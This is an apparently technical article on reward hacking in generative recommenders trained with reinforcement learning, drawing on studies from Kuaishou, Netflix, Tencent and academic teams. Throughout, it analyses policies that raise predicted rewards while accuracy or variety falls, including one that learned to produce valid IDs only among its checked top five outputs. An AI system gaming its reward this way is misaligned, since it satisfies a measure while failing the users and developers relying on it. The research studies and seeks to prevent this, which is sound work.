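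They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without any further training. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true reward R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

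Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly errors in the reward model overtake them. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. A KL penalty did not raise the true reward that the policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, and its effect was similar to stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues also derived how much of a predicted advantage is real. If the true values follow a normal distribution, and so do errors that average zero and are equally variable for every output, then

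expected true value = average + (prediction − average) × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where V_true and V_error are the variances of the true values and the errors. With standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, the last factor is 9/25, or 36%. An item with a prediction 10 points above average would turn out to be 3.6 points above average. Under these assumptions, a higher prediction always means a higher expected true value, so optimising harder never hurts. Because the true reward did fall in their experiments, some assumption must have failed or some other problem must have been present. Errors that are larger for unfamiliar items, as in the example of the obscure videos, would be enough.

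More feedback increases the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Raising K beyond roughly log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested this on text, again using a large reward model in place of human judges.

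### The Netflix and Stanford experiments

Chidambaram and colleagues looked for the same problem in generative recommenders, using three public datasets (MovieLens-1M, MovieLens-20M and Amazon Books) and a much larger private one from Netflix. Their base model was HSTU, a transformer-like architecture for recommendation, which they first trained to imitate users' past choices. The reward model was a small component added on top of HSTU that learned to predict the rating a user would give.

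The researchers then continued training with two methods that used the reward model. One was PPO, and the other was a version of DPO in which the model generated two recommendations and the reward model ranked them. For comparison, they trained other versions without the reward model, using the logged examples and giving more weight to those with higher observed rewards. On the public datasets, they tested only on cases where the user had given the held-out item at least 4.5 stars, since the aim was to find items people would like.

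To test whether PPO and DPO were exploiting errors in the reward model, the researchers compared the model with three simple predictors: the user's average rating, the item's average rating and the average of all ratings. The table gives the mean squared error of each (lower is better).

| Dataset | User average | Item average | Overall average | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 1.078 | 0.918 | 1.239 | 1.217 |
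| MovieLens-20M | 0.955 | 0.890 | 1.094 | 0.896 |
| Amazon Books | 1.158 | 0.729 | 1.187 | 1.107 |
| Netflix | 2.412 | 2.568 | 2.568 | 2.486 |

On MovieLens-1M, the reward model was barely better than predicting the same rating for every user and film, and its error was a third higher than the item average's. On Amazon Books, its error was about 50% higher than the item average's. It did better on the other two datasets, and on Netflix it had the lowest mean absolute error of the four predictors, at 1.916 against 2.442 for the item average. Chidambaram and colleagues describe even its best results as comparable to the item average, which understates its performance on Netflix.

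A reward model with low prediction error can still be useless to a policy. The user average had the lowest squared error on the Netflix data, but it gives every item the same score for a given user, so a policy could learn nothing from it. A better test would check whether the reward model ranks items correctly for the same user, including items chosen at random instead of by the old recommender.

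The next table shows how the policies changed relative to a baseline model. The baseline is the imitation model for the public datasets and, for Netflix, a model trained on examples weighted in proportion to their reward.

| Dataset | PPO: NDCG@10 | PPO: predicted reward | DPO: NDCG@10 | DPO: predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | −76.8% | +15.8% | −93.0% | −12.8% |
| MovieLens-20M | −33.6% | +0.4% | −88.8% | +17.7% |
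| Amazon Books | −71.3% | +4.0% | −97.6% | +13.5% |
| Netflix | −4.9% | +13.4% | −99.3% | +19.2% |

On Amazon Books, the imitation model had the right book in its top ten in 5.9% of cases. PPO reduced this to 1.8% and DPO to 0.2%, even though the reward model predicted higher user satisfaction with both. Weighting the logged examples by an exponential function of their observed reward improved NDCG@10 by 8.5% to 12.3% on the public datasets.

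### How much of the collapse was reward hacking

Chidambaram and colleagues write that PPO and DPO achieved the highest predicted rewards on all four datasets, and they take this as evidence of reward hacking. Their tables show this ranking only for Amazon Books. On MovieLens-1M, DPO had the lowest predicted reward of any method. On MovieLens-20M and Netflix, PPO had a lower predicted reward than the exponentially weighted model, which was trained without the reward model.

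A policy that hacks its reward must at least increase that reward. DPO on MovieLens-1M lost 93% of its accuracy while its predicted reward fell by 12.8%, so exploiting the reward model cannot fully explain the loss. PPO on MovieLens-20M lost a third of its accuracy while its predicted reward rose by only 0.4%. Something else, such as unstable training, probably caused much of the accuracy loss in both cases.

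PPO lost most on MovieLens-1M and Amazon Books, where the reward model was clearly worse than the item average, and least on Netflix, where the reward model was slightly better. We would expect this pattern if errors in the reward model caused the losses, but four datasets are too few to establish a relationship. DPO lost 89% or more on every dataset, however good the reward model was, which suggests a problem with DPO itself or with how the researchers set it up.

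One possible explanation for the joint fall in accuracy and predicted reward on MovieLens-1M is DPO's objective. Training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected items while the probabilities of both fall, which shifts probability to items outside the pair. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained with DPO and similar methods often deteriorate before completing one pass through the training data. Chidambaram and colleagues trained for 10 to 30 passes on the public datasets, although the collapse came early in training.

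Chidambaram and colleagues did not include a run with random rewards, which would have helped to show why accuracy collapsed. If it had collapsed under random rewards too, the training procedure would have been the cause. A later study included such a run.

### When the policy learns only what all users have in common

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a half-billion-parameter language model to recommend Amazon beauty and sports products. Their reward came from SASRec, an established recommendation model that scores how well an item follows from a user's history. Two earlier teams, working on MiniOneRec and ReRe, had found that accuracy fell when they used such scores as rewards. In ReRe, the reward rose as accuracy fell. Neither team identified which part of the score was responsible.

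Li and colleagues split each score into two parts: the item's average score across many users, and the amount by which the current user's score differs from that average. They trained separate policies with GRPO on the full score, on each part alone and on random numbers. To measure variety, they counted how many different items the policy ranked first for at least one test user. These are the results with semantic IDs:

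| Reward | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: HR@10 | Sports: different first items | Sports: HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Full SASRec score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item's average score only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus item's average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |

Training on the full score narrowed the recommendations sharply, especially for sports products. Training on random rewards changed almost nothing, so the training procedure itself did not cause the narrowing. On the beauty data, the narrowing was not visible in the overall hit rate, which hardly changed even though more than a third of the first-ranked items were no longer ranked first for anyone. But for users whose next item was moderately popular, the hit rate fell by roughly 9% to 56% across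 the four set-ups.

SASRec, by contrast, put 3,407 different beauty products first across users when it ranked the whole catalogue directly. Its scores therefore contained plenty of information about individual users that the policy failed to learn, probably because an item's average score is much easier to learn. A policy can favour a generally high-scoring item without using the user's history, and updates from all users push it in that direction more consistently than information specific to one user can.

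SASRec was also a less accurate recommender than the policy it was used to train. Its HR@10 on the beauty data was 6.95%, compared with 8.51% for the policy before GRPO. A less accurate reward model can still correct some of the policy's mistakes, but the accuracy gap is a reason to be cautious about training on SASRec's scores for long.

Subtracting each item's average score restored most or all of the variety, with mixed effects on accuracy. On the sports data, also dividing by how much the item's score varies between users worked better, raising the number of different first items to 1,652 and HR@10 to 4.64%. Making the KL penalty ten times stronger barely helped, leaving 847 different first items for beauty and 192 for sports.

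These results suggest another explanation for PPO's losses in the Netflix and Stanford study. A reward model that predicts ratings no better than the item's average probably contains little reliable information about individual users. In Li and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only the item's average cut HR@10 on the beauty data by 63%, so a policy could lose most of its accuracy even if the reward model got every item's average exactly right.

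Li and colleagues also found signs that training can cause harm by itself if the updates are too large. When they roughly tripled the learning rate in a variant where each product had its own token, random rewards reduced the number of different first items on the sports data from 463 to 356.

### Predicted and actual gains at Kuaishou

Unlike academic datasets, Kuaishou's live tests can show how users respond to new recommendations. The *OneRec Technical Report* compares several changes to the training procedure, all using the predicted view-through rate as the reward. The experiment that the team described as "slight reward hacking" stands out compared with two others.

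| Change to training | Predicted view-through rate | Watch time | Time in app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search instead of random sampling | +1.45% | +0.87% | +0.60% |
| 512 items per group instead of 128 | +2.04% | +0.48% | +0.33% |
| Samples from the current policy instead of the pre-trained one | +5.61% | +0.79% | +0.04% |

The larger a change's predicted gain was, the smaller its effect on time in the app, so choosing by predicted reward would have meant picking the worst change for that outcome. Watch time rose in all three tests, so users did respond to the new videos.

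Errors in the reward model can build up more when samples come from the current policy than when they come from the pre-trained model. The pre-trained model's samples stay close to the kinds of videos in the log, where the reward model has data. When the current policy supplies the samples, a video that the reward model overrates becomes more probable after one round, so it appears more often in the next. The reward model overrates it again, and the policy moves further in the same direction. The OneRec team still considers sampling from the current policy better because it lets the policy improve beyond the limits of the pre-trained model.

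Comparing the predicted and actual viewing rates of the videos each policy showed would test the team's explanation that the reward was badly chosen. If the rates matched under both policies, the predictions would be sound and the reward itself would be the problem. If the actual rate fell below the predicted rate only under the policy trained on its own samples, that policy would have found videos that the reward model overrates. The team's tables contain only the predicted rate.

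### Selecting with a reward model instead of training on it

Kuaishou's main live test is the best evidence that an imperfect reward model can still be useful. Selection by the reward model increased OneRec's gain in app time from 0.01% to 0.54% in the main app and from 0.06% to 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite. In the main app, likes also went from 2.00% below the old system to 2.43% above it, and comments from 1.56% below to 5.27% above. Because users actually gave these likes and comments, the reward model must have been right about many videos.

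The comparison with the old system somewhat overstates OneRec's gains. The team tested OneRec on requests that the old system would have answered with stored recommendations to save computing power at busy times. Against a version of the old system that computed fresh recommendations for every request, the gains in app time shrank to 0.20% and 0.55%. This has less effect on the estimate of selection's value, since the versions with and without selection replaced the same stored results. But both versions had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the test shows what selection adds to a trained policy, not how well it would work in place of that training.

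The team's tests with different numbers of generated items address that question more directly. Without reinforcement learning, going from 32 items to 512 raised time in the app by 1.76 percentage points. Adding reinforcement learning contributed 0.49 points with 32 items but only 0.09 with 512. If the system chose among the items using similar predictions, selecting from 512 items had already captured most of the gain that training could offer.

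Kuaishou's reward model also had far more data than the one in the Netflix and Stanford study. MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings, while OneRec's training pipeline processes about 18 billion examples a day. Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO and DPO to do better where reward models generalise well. The two studies' results may therefore differ as much because of the quality of the reward models as because of how the developers used them.

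Selection has a built-in limit that training lacks. If a system draws n items at random from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, no item can become more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw. If a video has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw, its chance of being selected from 512 draws is at most about one in 2,000, however much the reward model overrates it. With beam search, a video that isn't among the generated items cannot be selected. In training, the increases multiply from round to round. A video that becomes 1.2 times as likely in each round will be about 9,000 times as likely after 50 rounds.

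Selection is still subject to maximisation bias. The average P-Score of OneRec's results rose from 0.08 when the model generated 8 items to 0.39 when it generated 1,024. Some of this increase would have occurred even if all the items had been equally good, so only a live test can show how much of it benefits users.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, but the two methods gave fairly similar true rewards at the same score from the small reward model. Reinforcement learning even reached a higher peak true reward. These results suggest that training is not inherently worse than best-of-n. The main danger is training past that peak, which is easier to do when nothing limits how far the policy can move.

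It is also possible to use the reward model while the recommender is generating an item. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, did this for live streams on Kuaishou. At each step of beam search, their system ranks the possible next tokens j by

log P(j) + R(j)/β

where P(j) is the unchanged recommender's probability for the token and R(j) is a score from the reward model. This can save promising items that ordinary beam search would drop after the first token. The probability stays in the formula, so a token that the recommender considers very unlikely needs a very high reward to survive. On public data, moderate values of β worked best. When β was too small, the reward dominated and accuracy suffered.

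Yang and colleagues compared this method with DPO and GRPO on Kuaishou's data. They measured the predicted click rate and the hit rate, which is how often the item the user chose was among 604 generated candidates. Guiding the search towards clicks raised the predicted click rate by 3.23%, compared with 1.95% for GRPO and 0.97% for DPO. The hit rate fell slightly under all three, from 82.7% to between 82.1% and 82.3%. Guiding the search by a combined score for several kinds of feedback raised the hit rate to 83.6%, but raised the predicted click rate by only 0.86%.

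In a two-week live test, the click-guided version increased the actual click rate by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%. The increase in click rate was about an eighth of the predicted increase. The two are not strictly comparable, because the prediction covers all candidates and users see only some of them, but maximisation bias would produce this kind of shortfall. Yang and colleagues did not include DPO or GRPO in the live test, so it is not known whether those methods would have lost more of their predicted gains.

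Platforms still have a practical reason to train on the reward. Selection requires generating and scoring many items for every request, and the company behind OneRec handles more than 400,000 requests a second at peak. Reinforcement learning helped OneRec most when the model generated only 32 items, and the team values it partly because good results from few candidates cost less to serve.

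## How reward training produces invalid and repeated recommendations

Reinforcement learning can also make a recommender generate IDs that match no item, or keep recommending the same few items. Both problems can arise even when the reward is accurate, because they come partly from how the algorithm treats outputs that score below their group's average.

### Why most IDs match no item

Even if Kuaishou had five billion videos, each with its own ID, they would use less than 1% of OneRec's roughly 550 billion possible IDs. The surplus is deliberate. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, it leaves room for every video, and a larger vocabulary gives the model more parameters and better performance. Expanding the vocabulary from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens per position raised the P-Score by 4.75% and multiplied the number of possible IDs by 64.

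Every token appears in some video's ID, so only combinations of tokens can be invalid. The first two tokens form about 67 million pairs. If five billion videos were spread evenly over them, each pair would have about 75 videos, so only about 75 of the 8,192 possible third tokens would be valid. Supervised training teaches the model to pick a valid one fairly well, because the log contains only valid IDs.

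### How penalties squeeze out valid tokens

When the OneRec team added reinforcement learning, the share of the model's generated IDs that were valid fell below 50%. The invalid IDs wasted computation and left fewer videos to choose from.

The team blames the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland had described in language models. When a negative advantage lowers the probability of one output, the lost probability must go to other outputs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that most of it goes to the output that was already the most likely, and that less likely outputs can lose probability too.

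The cause lies in how the model turns its scores for the tokens into probabilities. It uses the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the token's score. A training step of size η that penalises one token raises the score of every other token by η times that token's current probability. For any two of the other tokens, j and k, the ratio of their probabilities changes as follows:

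new pⱼ/pₖ = old pⱼ/pₖ × exp(η(pⱼ − pₖ))

The more probable token's lead therefore always grows. The table shows this for a model choosing its third token from four valid options and one invalid one. The step size is 2, far larger than in real training, to make the effect visible after two steps.

| Token | At the start | After a penalty on C | After a further penalty on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | 50.0% | 71.0% | 89.0% |
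| B (valid) | 25.0% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| C (valid) | 15.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| D (valid) | 8.0% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| E (invalid) | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The first penalty lowered C's probability by 13.6 percentage points, but A's rose by 21. The rest of A's gain came from B, D and E, which had received no penalty. After the second penalty, D is less likely than the invalid token, although D started out four times as likely.

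A system that showed only the most likely item would still produce a valid one. But OneRec generates up to 512 items per request, so it also has to use tokens ranked far below A, where valid and invalid tokens now have similar probabilities. Real training also includes positive advantages, but the team says these change the distribution only slightly. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences, such as complete IDs, although it deals with language models.

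### A format reward and how the policy exploited it

Penalising invalid outputs would cause more squeezing. At the start of the example, applying the same penalty to E would cut its probability from 2% to 0.1% and the combined probability of B, C and D from 48% to 34%. A would gain the probability that the other four lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* finds that the effect is worse when the penalised output was already unlikely, as invalid IDs usually are after supervised training.

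The OneRec team therefore added a format reward. They selected some of the generated samples, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1 and discarded the invalid ones. They used these advantages directly, without subtracting the group's average, so the format reward never penalises a sample.

The team compared two ways of selecting samples for the format reward. The model generated 128 candidates each time, and the reward applied to either the five most probable or five chosen at random.

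Selecting the five most probable of the 128 samples quickly brought those five to 100% validity, but validity across all 128 rose at first and then fell. The policy had learned to write valid IDs only at the top of its list. Selecting five samples at random made the task harder, but overall validity rose steadily to 95%.

The problem was which samples the check covered. It made no mistakes, so a more accurate check would not have helped. A policy can earn the full reward on its five most probable outputs even if the other 123 are all invalid. When the five are chosen at random, their expected validity equals the average across all 128, so the policy can raise its expected reward only by making more of the 128 valid. The later fall probably happened because the format reward kept raising the probability of the same few outputs, while penalties from the main reward kept lowering the probability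 of the rest.

In live tests, the format reward increased time in the app by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%. The 0.13% increase is just above the team's threshold for significance.

### Making invalid outputs impossible

Constrained decoding prevents invalid outputs without a reward. A table lists which tokens can follow each partial sequence in the name of a real item. At each step, the system sets the scores of all other tokens to a very large negative number, which reduces their probabilities to almost zero. The same method can exclude items that break a platform's business rules. Maintaining such a table would be harder for Kuaishou's huge and growing catalogue, which may be why the company chose a reward.

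*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds constrained decoding into ReRe, a method that trains language models to recommend items by generating their titles. *MiniOneRec* (2025) uses similar techniques with semantic IDs.

Constrained decoding doesn't stop the model from sampling the same item several times. If an item has a probability of 50%, it will appear about eight times in a group of 16 random samples. Recommenders are especially prone to this because they choose from a limited catalogue, while a chatbot can phrase an answer in many ways. Tan and colleagues measure variety as the number of different items divided by the size of the group, so a group of 16 with only four different items scores 0.25. The algorithm learns little from such a group because it can compare only four items.

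They tried two remedies. Dynamic sampling generates 24 items and selects 16 for the group, keeping the logged item if it was generated and then preferring items not already selected. Beam search produces 16 different items by construction.

They also changed the reward. A matching reward gives every wrong item the same score, however highly the model ranked it. The ranking reward divides a total penalty of 1 among the wrong items, with larger shares for those the model gave a higher probability. If the logged item is third in a group of four, the items in first, second and fourth place get −0.49, −0.31 and −0.21.

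The table shows their results on Amazon's industrial and scientific products for a language model with half a billion parameters and no earlier training on recommendation.

| Sampling | Reward | HR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Matching | 14.47% | 10.44% |
| Dynamic | Matching | 15.40% | 11.22% |
| Beam search | Matching | 17.05% | 12.20% |
| Beam search | Matching plus ranking | 17.07% | 12.56% |
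| Beam search | Similarity of text to the logged item | 5.87% | 3.94% |
| Beam search | SASRec score | 8.89% | 4.14% |

Switching from random sampling to beam search helped far more than adding the ranking reward. With random sampling, variety fell sharply during training, and dynamic sampling only slowed the decline. The ranking reward left the hit rate almost unchanged but improved the order of the top ten, as expected from its design.

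ReRe also beat the other recommenders in the study, although it needed prior supervised training to do so on Yelp's reviews of local businesses. Skipping that training lowered its HR@10 on Yelp from 4.99% to 4.08%, below the best competing method's 4.92%. On the two Amazon datasets, ReRe did better without the training.

Drawing more samples helps only if the extra ones include something new. The OneRec team gained almost nothing by increasing its groups from 512 to 2,048 items. Time in the app was 1.78% above the old system with the larger groups and 1.82% above it with the smaller ones. The team suspects that the model's outputs were not varied enough to contain better videos.

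### What remains when every output is valid and different

The last two rows of the ReRe table show that reward hacking can occur even when outputs are valid and distinct. The text-similarity reward and the SASRec score both kept rising while accuracy fell. With the text-similarity reward, extending the list from five items to ten raised the hit rate by only 0.18 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the ranking reward. Because these models started without training on recommendation, their low accuracy partly reflects how little they learned from the rewards.

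Training can also collapse when invalid tokens are masked. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender on reviews from the video game store Steam, running GRPO and four related algorithms three times each. In all 15 runs, HR@10 eventually fell more than two percentage points below its best value.

Zheng and colleagues also blame the penalties for collapses in accuracy. GRPO's clipping does not limit the update for a penalised token that has become more likely since the system sampled it, and the update grows as the token becomes more likely. In their experiments on Amazon sports products, accuracy collapsed just as the negative updates became much larger than the positive ones. Their alternative algorithm limits both kinds of update and did not collapse in any of its three Steam runs. However, its best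 accuracy was hardly better than that of the other algorithms, so a developer who saved one of their best checkpoints before the collapse would have lost little accuracy. Its HR@10 reached 9.0%, compared with 8.7% to 9.1% for the others, all up from 7.6% after supervised training.

Beam search ensures that one user's list contains no repeats, but many users can still get the same items. In *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this on data from 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform, and on three public datasets. They calculated the share of all recommendations that went to the five most frequent items, before and after GRPO. They also measured the hit rate when the correct item was one of the less popular ones, using lists of 240 items for 1688 and 20 for the public datasets.

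| Dataset | Top five items' share: before | After | Hit rate, less popular items: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 0.27% | 0.35% | 53.02% | 49.98% |
| Amazon pet supplies | 4.30% | 5.81% | 0.94% | 0.88% |
| Amazon beauty | 4.36% | 3.99% | 0.61% | 1.08% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6.21% | 5.63% | 6.53% | 7.89% |

GRPO made recommendations more concentrated on two datasets and less concentrated on the other two. Less popular items became harder to find where the top five items gained share and easier to find where the top five lost it. Reward training therefore doesn't always reduce variety. The much sharper narrowing that Li and colleagues found came from using SASRec's scores as the reward.

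The sampling method can hurt the lower part of the list. Beam search fills each group with the items the model ranks highest for that user. A matching reward therefore penalises these items, and the ranking reward penalises the most likely ones most. Chen and colleagues combined beam search with these rewards and constrained decoding in the experiments where longer candidate lists got worse. On office products, the average entropy of the model's distribution over items fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats, equivalent to going from about 400 equally likely items to about 22.

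Chen and colleagues found that training also changed the order of the items, which a sharper distribution alone need not do. Across their five datasets, 14% to 22% of the logged items that had been in the top 500 dropped out. Training repeatedly penalizes items that are plausible for many users but rarely the one a user chose next, so the model also ranks them lower for similar users who would have chosen them. In roughly the quarter of cases where the correct item had been penalized most, hit@500 fell by 23.4 percentage points.

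*Learning from Unreachable Rewards* reports a similar trade-off in much shorter lists. On the musical instruments dataset, training with an exact-match reward raised HR@5 from 9.3% to 10.3% but lowered HR@50 from 18.4% to 16.8%. HR@50 also fell on the paper's other two datasets.

Chen and colleagues repaired most of the damage by adding a penalty that covers items outside the sampled group. For each user, they drew 16 unsampled items that shared their first token or first two tokens with a sampled one. The penalty applies when training changes the probabilities of these 16 items relative to one another. On office products, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 percentage points of hit@500 lost in reinforcement learning and kept the improvement at the top of the list. On the other four datasets, hit@500 returned to its level before reinforcement learning or slightly above it.

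## How several rewards are combined into one

Platforms usually want several things from a recommendation. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals, which come from users, creators and the platform itself. GRPO updates the policy with a single advantage for each item, so developers have to combine either the rewards themselves or the advantages computed from each reward. Combining them can also make reward hacking harder. A misleading headline earns clicks but little reading time, so it should do worse under a reward that counts both than under one that counts only clicks.

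### When a second measure helps

This defence works only if the measures don't overrate the same items. Suppose two predictions each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

10 × √((1 + ρ)/2)

This comes to 7.1 points if the errors are unrelated, 9.5 if their correlation is 0.8, and 10 if the two predictions always err together, in which case the second prediction gives no protection.

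The same applies to measures that are accurate but differ from what benefits users. A video that promises a surprise at the end and has none scores well on both clicks and watch time, so adding the two would not reveal that it disappoints viewers. Counting presses of a "dislike" button might, if enough of those viewers press it.

A second measure must also be related to what users want. Random numbers don't share a click prediction's errors, but adding them to the reward would only make it noisier.

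### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OneMall*, describe a recommender for Kuaishou's shopping services that does this with predictions from the platform's existing ranking model:

r = α × P(click) + β × P(click and purchase) + γ × (predicted commercial value)

The weights α, β and γ were set to 1, 30 and 1 to bring the three terms to a similar size. For the ten highest-ranked items, the terms averaged 0.078, 0.073 and 0.098 before reinforcement learning. With these weights, one extra percentage point of purchase probability raises the reward as much as 30 extra points of click probability.

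Reward terms of similar size can have very different influence. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a term matters only as much as it varies within the group. After GRPO, the average reward of OneMall's top ten items rose from 0.249 to 0.261. The purchase term contributed about 60% of that increase, commercial value about a third, and clicks only about 5%.

All three predictions come from one model, so they may well share errors. Because a purchase requires a click, a model that overestimates the chance of a click will probably also overestimate the chance of a click and purchase. The three terms therefore give less protection than three independent measurements would. The same ranking model also predicted the increase in reward, so the increase shows that the policy learned to score better but doesn't show that shoppers responded.

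Some platforms use more elaborate formulas. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pantheon*, give a simplified version of the one that Kuaishou used for years to rank live streams:

score = (1 + P(click))^α × (1 + P(long view))^β + γ × P(effective view) + …

Engineers can search for good values of α, β and γ on logged data, but the search needs a target. In the example by Cao and colleagues, the target is 2 times the score's accuracy at ranking clicks plus 5 times its accuracy at ranking long views. The 2 and the 5 come from expert judgement, so the search still depends on hand-picked weights, which are now in the target.

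### Learning the combined score

Kuaishou has replaced such formulas with a learned score, first for ranking live streams and then, as the P-Score, for training OneRec. The P-Score model has a separate sub-network, or tower, for each kind of behaviour, such as clicking, liking or watching for a long time. Each tower learns to predict its own behaviour. A final network takes the towers' internal representations, along with information about the user and the video, and outputs one number p between 0 and 1. It learns from all the behaviours at once by minimising

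L = Σₖ wₖ × [−yₖ log p − (1 − yₖ) log(1 − p)]

Here yₖ is 1 if the user showed behaviour k and 0 if not, and wₖ is that behaviour's weight. The *OneRec Technical Report* presents this as a personalised alternative to a weighted sum, which treats all users alike.

The loss function suggests a smaller difference. When a user clicks but doesn't like, the same p has to fit both a 1 and a 0, so it settles on a compromise. If qₖ is the true probability of behaviour k for this user and video, the loss is lowest at

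p = Σₖ wₖqₖ / Σₖ wₖ

This is a weighted average with the same weights for everyone. With a weight of 1 for clicks and 5 for likes, a video with a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a like would score (0.30 + 5 × 0.02)/6, or about 0.067. Personal information helps the model estimate the probabilities, but a like is still worth five clicks for every user. A real network won't fit perfectly, so its scores may depart from this average. Still, learning the score probably helps mainly by improving accuracy, not by changing how one behaviour is weighed against another.

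The weights matter as much here as in an ordinary sum, and Cao and colleagues search for them automatically. They keep a base model and a challenger. If the challenger ranks live streams more accurately for every user behaviour, it becomes the new base. Otherwise, they slightly raise the weight of the behaviour with the largest gap and continue training. This rule rejects a model that gets better at predicting clicks by getting worse at predicting likes. But it checks accuracy on streams that users have already seen, not what a policy would recommend to maximise the score.

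The next table shows how much information remains after several predictions are combined into one score. It gives the chance that a stream that received a certain behaviour from a user scores higher than one that didn't, averaged over users. Guessing would give 50%.

| Behaviour | Separate prediction | Hand-tuned formula | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 66.49% | 57.61% | 59.94% |
| Like | 74.73% | 68.32% | 71.62% |
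| Long view | 69.56% | 65.81% | 67.46% |
| Click | 64.18% | 61.21% | 63.76% |

The learned score beat the formula for every behaviour, and most of that improvement remained when the network received only the finished predictions instead of the towers' richer representations. Both combined scores were less accurate than the separate predictions. The learned score lost the least accuracy for clicks and the most for follows, where the separate prediction beat guessing by 16.5 points and the learned score lost 6.6 of them. A policy trained on such a score would get a good signal about clicks but a rather weak one about follows.

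### Putting rewards on the same scale

When developers add rewards in their original units, the reward that varies most dominates the sum. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first accounts for 99% of the sum's variance. GRPO's advantages then depend almost entirely on that reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy improves one objective while worsening the others. It reweights each reward according to its variance, and it worked better than GRPO on simple choice problems, machine translation and instruction following.

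Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from the chip company Nvidia, standardise each reward separately within the group, which gives a GRPO advantage Aₖ for each reward k, and only then add these up with weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. For example, two groups might each contain two outputs, scored on two pass-or-fail tests. The worse output fails both tests in each group, while the better output passes one test in the first group and both in the second. GRPO gives the better output the same advantage in both groups, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage in the second group.

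Liu and colleagues tested GDPO only on language models. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. All four figures are averages of five runs.

When predicted like rates within a group differ by only a thousandth, standardising each reward separately makes those differences as influential as large, real differences in watch time. This drawback matters more in recommendation, where many rewards are uncertain predictions.

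Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *S-GRec*, tested the scale problem in a generative recommender. Their second reward came from a 4-billion-parameter language model that judged how well each item suited the user. Its errors were very different from those of the main reward. The team at Tencent trained the model on about 20,000 ratings and 40,000 comparisons that people had checked. The model rates an item's fit with the user's long-term interests, its fit with their developing interests, and its novelty, then combines the ratings using weights chosen for that user. On Amazon data, the main reward came from the next item in the user's log.

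| Reward | Office products: HR@10 | Industrial products: HR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 16.34% | 15.86% |
| Main reward plus judge's score, unscaled | 9.04% | 5.85% |
| Both standardised separately, then added | 15.15% | 13.48% |
| Judge counted only when it agrees | 16.89% | 16.32% |

Adding the unscaled scores sharply lowered the hit rate. Standardising them recovered most of the loss, but the hit rate was still lower than with no judge. It may understate the judge's value here, because it gives no credit for other items the user would have enjoyed.

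The best results came from a rule that lets the judge contribute only when its advantage has the same sign as the main one:

A = A_main + λ × A_judge

The total is the main advantage plus λ times a judge's advantage. If the two advantages have different signs, λ is 0. If their signs match, λ is the smaller advantage divided by the larger, ignoring signs. For example, if the main advantage is +1.0, a judge's advantage of +1.5 gives λ = 0.67 and a total of +2.0. A judge's advantage of −1.5 leaves the total at +1.0, whereas a plain sum would give −0.5.

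The judge's score can therefore reinforce the main reward but never override it. This fits Jiang and colleagues' aim of protecting the platform's revenue, but it gives up much of the protection against reward hacking. An item that exploits the main reward keeps its full advantage however badly the judge rates it, and falls behind only items that score well on both rewards.

The judge and the main reward agreed in 45.4% of cases on the Amazon data and in 49.8% on Tencent's advertising system. Two unrelated signals that were each positive half the time would agree in 50%. Agreement this low suggests that the judge and the main reward probably share few errors, but also that they may not measure the same thing.

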